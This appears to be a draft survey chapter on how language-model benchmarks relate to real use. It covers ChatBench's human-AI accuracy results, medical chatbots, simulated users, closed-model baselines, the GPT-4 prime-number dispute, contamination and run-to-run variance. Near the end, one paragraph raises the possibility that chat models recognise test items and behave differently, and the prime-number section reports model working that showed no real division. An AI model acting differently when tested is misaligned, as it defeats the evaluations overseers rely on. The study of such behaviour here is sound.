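| Subject | Chatbot | People alone | Model, letter only | Model, free text | Joint, direct to AI | Joint, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| High school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
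| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school mathematics | Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics | Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Conceptual physics | Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

Letter-only scores differed from joint accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores by 10. The letter-only scores were mostly too low, probably because the models had to answer mathematics questions without writing out their working. Letting the models write removed about half of the error, but the remaining error differed in direction between the two models. Free-text scores were 7 to 21 points too high for GPT-4o in every subject except moral scenarios. For Llama, they were about right in mathematics but more than 20 points too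 low in moral scenarios. People were much better than Llama at moral scenarios and mostly kept to their own judgement.

GPT-4o raised people's accuracy in physics from 55% to 84%, but they would have scored 97% if they had given it each full question and submitted its answer. None of the ten rows shows a joint accuracy significantly higher than both the person's accuracy alone and the model's accuracy alone.

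The gap between the models also shrank. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in free text, but its users led Llama's users by only 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. Some of this may be chance, because Llama's users did slightly better on their own, averaging 58% over the five subjects compared with 55% for GPT-4o's users. Measured by improvement over solo accuracy, GPT-4o's lead was about 12 points in one condition and 9 in the other, so at least about half of the gap still disappeared. Chang and colleagues point out that this could affect which model a developer chooses, for example if a small model can run on the user's own device.

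Scores for individual questions were harder to predict than averages. The correlation between free-text accuracy and joint accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Because only a limited number of people answered each question, random variation would lower the correlation even if the two measured the same thing. To find out by how much, the researchers replaced the number of people who got question $q$ right with a random draw,

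$$x_q\sim\text{Binomial}(n_q,p_q)$$

where $n_q$ is the number of people who answered and $p_q$ is the model's free-text accuracy. If ten people answered a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, for instance, the draw counts the successes in ten attempts with an 80% chance each. The correlation between these simulated results and the model's accuracy was 0.88 to 0.94, so small numbers explain little of the shortfall.

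### What people leave out and what they catch

A benchmark score would describe a conversation well if the person typed the question almost word for word, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. Only 34% of the conversations went this way.

In one of the study's questions, a bag holds 4 red and 6 blue marbles, and someone draws two without replacing the first. The task is to find the probability that both have the same colour, and the correct option is 7/15. In an invented conversation, a participant types the numbers and asks for the chance of getting the same colour twice, but doesn't mention that the first marble stays out. The chatbot assumes that it goes back in and calculates 0.52, which is correct under that assumption. None of the options equals 0.52, so the participant picks the closest, 8/15, and gets the question wrong.

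To study such failures, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always got right in free text but a participant got wrong after talking to it. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong one 21% of the time and no clear answer 43% of the time. In 69% of the conversations, the participant's first substantive message was not a near-exact copy of the question. The researchers conclude that the change in wording caused most of the failures. This is plausible, but many successful conversations probably also started with a reworded question, so the 69% would be more informative alongside the same figure for successes. In the 36% of conversations where the model gave the right answer, participants still submitted a wrong one.

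People can also correct a chatbot's wrong answer. Another question is which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. In a second invented conversation, the chatbot picks 458, explaining that it rounds to 400. The participant sees that 458 is closer to 500, checks the other numbers and correctly chooses 559.

Chang and colleagues found cases of people correcting the model among questions that a participant answered correctly but the model got right less than 10% of the time in free text. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, so the participant's messages may have helped it. In the others, the participant chose the right option without getting it from the model, though some of these choices must have been lucky guesses. People corrected Llama more often than GPT-4o, which helps explain why the gap between the models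 narrowed.

In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones after talking to a chatbot.

### Patients who must describe their own symptoms

An exam question already contains the relevant facts, whereas a patient has to decide what is worth mentioning. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the *preformulation gap*. Its main evidence from patients' use of chatbots is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

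This 60-point gap is far larger than any in the ChatBench free-text results. ChatBench participants had the full question and four options in front of them, so they could notice when an answer matched none of the options, but a patient at home has no such list. The two percentages show that a model's accuracy on a written case can be a very poor estimate of what its users will conclude. To judge whether the chatbots helped, we would also need to know how well people do without one.

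Doctors close the preformulation gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* therefore proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

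The style of the messages matters too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five frontier models on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), using both exam-style and patient-style messages. As its title indicates, it attributes some apparent failures to the test format. No patients took part, so it can't show how people would describe their symptoms or act on the advice.

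### Simulated users as a cheaper test

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues also tried to predict joint accuracy with a simulated user. They gave GPT-4o a question and told it to write messages as a real user would, then choose an option once the conversation had answered the question. They fine-tuned another version on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. A conversation with $k$ user messages provided $k+1$ training examples, one for each message and one for the final choice.

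The table shows how well each method predicted joint accuracy on the other 159 questions, leaving out those with fewer than five human answers. The error is the average distance between predicted and actual joint accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama: correlation | Llama: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
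| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, not tuned | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user, tuned | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Without tuning, the simulated user predicted which questions people would get right less accurately than giving the model the full question did. It seldom made the mistakes people make, so it predicted perfect accuracy for far too many questions. Tuning raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. But for Llama, the tuned simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than that of the free-text score, which requires no simulated user. The test used the same two chatbots as the training conversations, so these results don't show whether the simulator can predict how people will do with a new model, which is what a developer would mostly want to know.

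Later comparisons with real users found similar weaknesses. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found they fell well short of the range of real users' behaviour. Giving simulators user profiles helps somewhat. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with profiles agreed better with people's ratings of assistants.

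A simulator can be useful without being accurate in every respect. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one assistant with a simulator that had learned from human conversations, and another with a chat model playing the user. Real users then compared the two, and the first won 57.3% of the time (±3.8 points). The advantage is modest, but because people judged the result, it is good evidence for training simulators on human data.

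### Base models and chat models as users

Chat tuning teaches a model to write like an assistant, which could make it worse at writing like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model also received a short summary of what the user wanted.

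The researchers measured how well models predicted real users' messages by *perplexity*. For $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the text before token $x_i$. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The table gives results on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations.

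| Model size | Base model | Chat model | Base model trained as a user | Chat model trained as a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 53.5 | 20.8 | 10.3 | 18.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 | 27.3 |

Before this training, the base models predicted users' messages worse than the chat models did, possibly because they had not been tuned on the layout of a conversation, as chat models are. After it, the models that had started as base models were clearly better, so a base model is the better starting point here for training a simulated user.

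The assistant's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On 65 mathematics and programming problems, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the user was played by UserLM-8b, the 8-billion-parameter user model. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but it may be too low. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the original problem, such as a particular name for a function. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but no people played the user on these problems, so it isn't clear which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users.

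A chat model can also become a fairly good simulated user with enough training. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on real users' messages. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying what the user wanted and for fooling a classifier trained to recognise simulated users. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps, because a simulator trained against a fixed one learned a narrow style that fooled only that classifier.

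A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as switching roles, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors.

| User | Passes as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to act as a user | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, the new model | 71.8% | 46.2% |
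| Real users | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 does much better than UserLM-8b even though it started from a chat model. Its training data and methods also changed, so this doesn't contradict the earlier comparison of starting points. For requests with seven parts, only 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid. A conversation can also be valid by this definition and still lead to a different result from the one a person would get. Gul and colleagues did not compare the scores assistants get with real users to those they get with simulated users.

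Base models have a clearer advantage in predicting how people behave outside conversations with assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that chat tuning consistently made models' behaviour less like people's, across model families and sizes, and that the effect was larger in newer models. In *SimBench* (2025), base models were generally more accurate when people's answers varied widely, while instruction-tuned models did better when people mostly agreed. If a question divides people evenly, a model that has learned to favour one good answer will misrepresent them.

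*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that preference training, in which a model learns which responses people prefer, can make its responses less like people's. Training directly on people's responses made the model's responses harder to distinguish from theirs. This fits the results with simulated users, where learning from what users wrote helped more than instructing the model to imitate them.

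### People, interfaces and newer models

Joint accuracy depends on who is using the model, how hard they try and what the interface lets them do. One could object that ChatBench therefore measures people and a website as much as GPT-4o. The clearest example is the ban on copying, which Chang and colleagues imposed to imitate someone with a question in mind and no text to paste. They regard the free-text score as a good estimate for people who do paste. But retyping a long mathematics problem encourages people to shorten it, so the ban may have caused some of the missing details. Pay probably mattered less, since the small bonus for right answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points in the pilots.

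The objection is a good reason not to treat 84% in physics as a fixed property of GPT-4o. It is weaker against the comparison between models, because people were randomly assigned a chatbot and the interface was the same for both. It also doesn't make a free-text score a good forecast of what users will achieve, since every product has users and an interface.

How much the model matters relative to its users probably varies by task. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), three-person teams forecast real events, some with access to one of four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. The people's own capabilities predicted the results, but the models' benchmark scores did not. However, only 14 teams had a model, an average of three or four per model, which is too few to rule out a substantial difference between the models.

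Nobody appears to have repeated ChatBench with current models. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) comes closest. In that study, people answered questions with document-searching assistants that used models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models gained more from human involvement than the largest one, and the accuracy gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models closed. This supports the finding that people can reduce the difference between models, though the study didn't test today's strongest ones.

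People may have less to add as models improve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was on average 19 points more accurate than people across nine datasets. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people with the most successful kind of AI assistance scored 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone, a difference of less than one question.

A current model would make few mistakes for participants to catch on ChatBench's elementary mathematics, but they could still forget to tell it that the first marble stays out of the bag. The gap between free-text and joint accuracy should shrink if newer models ask about such missing details before they calculate. If they are no better at noticing that information is missing, the gap could persist or even grow as their solo scores rise. A repeat of the study could let half of the participants paste the question,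 to separate the models' handling of missing information from the effect of the interface.

<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher asked whether the tool's refusal of the Bean et al. preprint ("not to be used or sought elsewhere") also rules out the journal version. No decision was recorded, so this section does not draw on the journal version or on The Decoder's report of it. The study appears only as another paper describes it. Its detailed design and control-group results, which the brief asked for, are therefore missing and can be added if you clear the source. -->

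## Chat services as research baselines

Anyone who wants to repeat ChatBench with its original models can download Llama 3.1 8B, but can use GPT-4o only as long as OpenAI offers it. Many other experiments on commercial models also depend on the company continuing to offer the model. This matters most when the model is a *baseline*, the existing system with which researchers compare a new one. For years the usual baseline in NLP was a model like BERT, which any laboratory could run and keep.

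### Fixed weights and changing services

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an *open-weight model* as one whose weights, tokenizer and code anyone can download and run. A *closed model* takes in text and returns text, and the company that hosts it controls everything in between. ChatGPT in a web browser is the clearest example.

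| | Downloaded model | Chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same | The company can change or withdraw them |
| System message | The researcher writes it | Usually hidden in the web interface |
| Sampling | The researcher controls it | Partly adjustable, but never fully repeatable |
| Filters, web search, memory of earlier chats | Absent unless the researcher adds them | May affect the answer without the researcher's knowledge |
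| Token probabilities | All available | Few or none |
| Training data | Known only if the developer publishes them | Known only if the developer publishes them |

A chat service's hidden parts make it hard to know what its score measures. A language model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so an arithmetic score from a service that might contain a calculator is weak evidence of the model's own ability. Michaelov and colleagues call this the *credit assignment problem*.

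A company's programming interface (API) removes some of the uncertainty, because researchers can often choose a dated version, or *snapshot*, and write their own system message. But companies retire snapshots, and an undated model name can start to refer to a newer one. A downloaded model's output can also change with hardware, software versions and numerical precision, but researchers can record these details, which companies rarely disclose for the models they host.

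### The prime-number dispute

The best-known example of a chat service changing over time comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version usually skipped the reasoning and answered "No".

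Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed the common view that this result proved GPT-4 had got worse. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They argued that none of the four versions could do the task, and that the updates had only changed each model's default answer.

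A balanced test of 50 primes and 50 composites would have revealed a change of default immediately.

| Model | Primes right | Composites right | Accuracy on all 100 | Accuracy on primes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Can tell them apart | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The same holds for a model that guesses. If it answers "prime" with probability $q$ whatever the number is, its expected accuracy on the balanced test is

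$$0.5\,q+0.5\,(1-q)=0.5$$

so changing $q$ has no effect. On primes alone, the expected accuracy is $q$ itself. The original test therefore measured how often each version said "prime". It is an extreme case of what happened on RTE, where part of ChatGPT's higher score came from answering "entail" more often.

Chen and colleagues later revised their paper to test GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. It scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, a fall of 33 points instead of the original 95. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, which is close to the June score but well below the March one. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have classified about 70% of the composites correctly.

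This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March version labelled nearly every composite as prime. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference, since the March version could apparently recognise easier composites than the ones they used. They tested only products of two primes above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 meet this condition. A model can reject 15,555 because it ends in 5, but it has to do some arithmetic to find that 1,147 is 31 times 37.

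A changed default therefore explains most of the original collapse, but not the whole change in GPT-4. It is harder to say whether the rest was a lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which companies don't repeat for an update, and that later tuning mostly affects which capabilities a model displays. This is an assumption, not a result of their test. The short answers support it to some extent, since a model that skips the working can fail at a task it could otherwise do. In slides from October 2023, they also say that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability.

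However, the written working was not always genuine. One response from the March version listed the possible prime factors of 19,997 and then stated that none of them divided it, without showing any division. The answer was correct, but a model that always answers "prime" could have written the same response.

Scoring rules caused other apparent changes. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first, then reason and conclude that the number was prime, but it was scored on its first answer. In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's responses that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this test didn't check whether the code was correct.

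They also acknowledge that the difference between ability and behaviour doesn't help someone whose program has stopped working. It matters more to researchers, because "GPT-4 can no longer recognise primes" and "GPT-4 now needs a different prompt" are different findings. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) still lists as a key finding that ChatGPT's performance degrades with time. The 2023 comparison doesn't support such a general statement well. For example, both models improved by about two points on visual puzzles.

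### Test questions sent to ChatGPT

Researchers can change a service themselves by testing it. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the web interface, but not on text sent through the API after 1 March 2023. In 90 of the 212 relevant papers, researchers had used the web interface. Together they had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, including nearly all of the material in just over half of the datasets. They had also sent almost the whole test set of SAMSum, the collection of chats that several groups had asked ChatGPT to summarize.

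These items came with instructions, and sometimes with correct answers as solved examples. Even without answers, training on them could give a model an advantage, because further training on text from a field usually helps with tasks in that field. They would also be hard to filter out, since researchers often reword or shorten test questions. Keeping a dataset off the web does not prevent this problem if someone has pasted it into a chat service.

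The 4.7 million items are an estimate of what OpenAI could have used, which may be more than it did use. When a paper gave no sign of sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its researchers had sent the whole dataset, so the count may be too high in some cases. They did not measure how much using the data would have raised any score.

Their findings on unequal comparisons are more direct. The table is based on their counts.

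| | Peer-reviewed papers (70) | Preprints (142) |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with an open model or another method | 30 (43%) | 71 (50%) |
| Compared systems on different amounts of data | 34 (49%) | 54 (38%) |
| Compared systems on the same data | 6 (9%) | 17 (12%) |
| Reported the version of the model | 29 (41%) | 33 (23%) |

Only 23 of the 212 papers compared ChatGPT with something else on the same data. Usually, the researchers had tested ChatGPT on a small random sample and the other systems on the full dataset. Some samples had only 10 to 50 items. With ten items per system, a difference of 8 right answers to 3 is not statistically significant by the usual standard (Fisher's exact test gives $p=0.07$), and it would take a difference of about 8 to 2 to reach significance.

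The researchers could have avoided these problems even with a chat service. They could have tested every system on the same sample, and from March 2023 they could have used the API. Peer review doesn't seem to have improved the comparisons much.

### Contamination in models anyone can download

Contamination is a problem for any model trained on web text, because benchmark questions are on the web. With a chat service, the questions can also reach the model through its users, and contamination is harder to detect. Godey and colleagues, whose French and English models were discussed earlier for their scores with and without a chat template, investigated contamination from web text in models with published training data.

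About 1% of MMLU questions appeared word for word in the training data for the first generation of OLMo, and 24% in the data for OLMo 2. Some matches are meaningless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", but others come from a website that had published many of the electrical engineering questions with their answers. Filters that select high-quality web pages can make the leakage worse because they tend to rate leaked test questions very highly.

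OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matching questions than on the others, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 points higher on the same split. Contamination may explain both gaps, or the matching questions may be easier. Nobody outside Meta can search Llama's training data to check whether it contains them too. Open data therefore let researchers find leaked questions, but a comparison like this can't show how much those questions raised the score.

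The researchers then deliberately contaminated their own models by mixing benchmark test questions into the last stage of training in different proportions. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on English tests with solved examples rose only from 68.1 to 74.0, well short of a perfect score. The quality of its stories declined moderately.

They also tested the models on benchmarks they had kept out of the contaminated data. These were CareQA (medical knowledge), PROST (reasoning about physical objects), StoryCloze (identifying the right ending to a story) and ANLI (natural language inference).

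| Share of test questions in the final data | CareQA | PROST | StoryCloze | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 32.8 | 74.0 | 40.5 |
| 8% | 55.2 | 33.1 | 74.1 | 41.2 |
| 16% | 56.3 | 34.3 | 74.7 | 39.8 |
| 50% | 54.8 | 36.3 | 75.0 | 40.2 |

The score on CareQA rose by up to 17 points, while the other scores changed little. The experiment doesn't show why. The contaminated data included multiple-choice questions with their options in shuffled orders, so the model may have become better at the format, or it may have learned facts that CareQA also tests. Either way, a contaminated model could pass a common check for contamination, which is to give the model a new benchmark and see whether its score drops sharply.

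A chat model might also detect a test without having seen its questions, because benchmark items, with their lettered options and instructions to answer with a single letter, look unlike most requests. If the model then behaved differently, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour with users, even on a new and private benchmark. This could happen with a downloaded model as easily as with a service. One check is to pose the same problem as a test item and as an ordinary request, though a difference could also come from the wording.

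### Whether closed models make bad baselines

In April 2023, the NLP researcher Anna Rogers, with help from nine colleagues, argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that papers should not have to include models like GPT-4. Rogers (2023) proposes that reviewers may not demand a comparison with a model unless it is open and reasonably reproducible. A model counts as open if people can download it, run it offline and share it, and if its developers document the training data for each version.

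The argument applies to the usual kinds of NLP paper. If researchers claim that their new method beats GPT-4, they can't rule out that GPT-4 already uses something similar, because they don't know how it works. They also can't tell whether GPT-4 had seen the test questions, or whether their advantage comes from the method or from differences in size, data or luck. A new benchmark may be usable only once, because OpenAI can train on the questions as soon as a single researcher submits them without opting out.

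Papers on what a model can do have a similar problem. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly, but they would have been much less surprised if they had known that its training data contained many games. Reporting failures also has a drawback because the company can fix the reported cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

Hundreds of millions of people rely on chat services built on closed models, so research that leaves these services out may reveal little about how AI affects its users. For this reason, Rogers goes too far in concluding that researchers cannot meaningfully study closed models as far as scientific publications are concerned. ChatBench, for example, had to use GPT-4o itself to measure what people achieve with it. Readers choosing a classifier also want to know whether it beats a service that anyone can buy. On legal references, Claude Opus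 4.6 did slightly better than a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa. That result is useful to someone who needs the references, even though it doesn't show which part of Claude's design or training made the difference.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Rogers also considers independent analysis of commercial systems necessary, and recommends studying how users trust them and whom they harm. The proposed rule would stop reviewers from requiring a closed baseline but would still let authors include one. The proposal has had some influence. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major NLP conferences, now advises reviewers not to ask for closed baselines.

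Michaelov and colleagues offer a more precise criterion for when a closed model is suitable, based on the kind of claim a paper makes. A closed model is good enough to show that some system can do a task, because a single success proves it, or to produce something others can check, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring how well a closed model performs in general, or comparing it with others, would require stable versions that remain available. Researchers cannot explain a result by the model's internal workings without access to its weights.

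They also argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model over an open one. This seems too strict for practical questions. If a service beats an open model by 30 points on the same questions on the same day, that gap is still informative even if the service's exact version is uncertain. The result may not apply to later versions, but researchers can state that limit. An open baseline is much better for testing a claim that a new training method works, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

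### Versions, dates and repeated runs

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist with three questions. Does the paper make claims about how a model will behave beyond the outputs collected? If so, can readers identify the exact system, and is it stable and available to them? Is there enough information about the model to support such claims? For a downloaded model, authors should at least give a link and the download date. For a service, they should report the approximate version and the dates of the experiment. A date helps readers see when they shouldn't expect the same behaviour, though it can't guarantee that the behaviour will stay the same.

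Balloccu and colleagues also recommend reporting the prompts and how the researchers arrived at them, random seeds, the exact sample of test items and any test data that a company could have used for training. They advise rerunning older systems on that sample instead of copying their published scores. The Association for Computational Linguistics already publishes authors' answers to a checklist with their papers, as it did for a survey of peer review by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), and that checklist could include questions about these details.

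Settings and dates don't remove the randomness in a model's responses, so a test may need several runs. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly. With $n$ questions and $K$ independent runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across questions and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variation between runs. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the model has a 90% chance on half of them and a 50% chance on the rest. Then $\sigma_q^2$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.17. The standard error is 3.2 points with one run and 1.7 with ten. No number of runs would bring it below 1.4, because the 200 questions are themselves only a sample. After that, only more questions help.

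If two laboratories each run the same 200 questions once, their scores will typically differ by about 4 points by chance. A 4-point gap between two published scores for a chat service is therefore no evidence that the company changed anything. If each laboratory averages ten runs, the typical difference falls to 1.3 points, and a 4-point gap would be worth investigating.

Publishing the model's responses also helps, because they remain available after the company withdraws the model. Both GPT-3.5 snapshots from the prime-number test are no longer available. But Chen and colleagues had released their questions and the models' responses, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read the supposed working and see that the divisions were missing.

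<!-- Note for the editor: (1) No page supplied for this section measures whether chat models recognise tests, so that paragraph has no 2025–2026 figure. Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" is a candidate to fetch. (2) No page proposes a standard for repeated runs, so the calculation there is the author's own. (3) The supplied text of Chen, Zaharia and Zou is the first version. The revised figures (84.0% and 51.1% on 500 primes and 500 composites) come from the researcher's note and should be checked against the revised paper. -->
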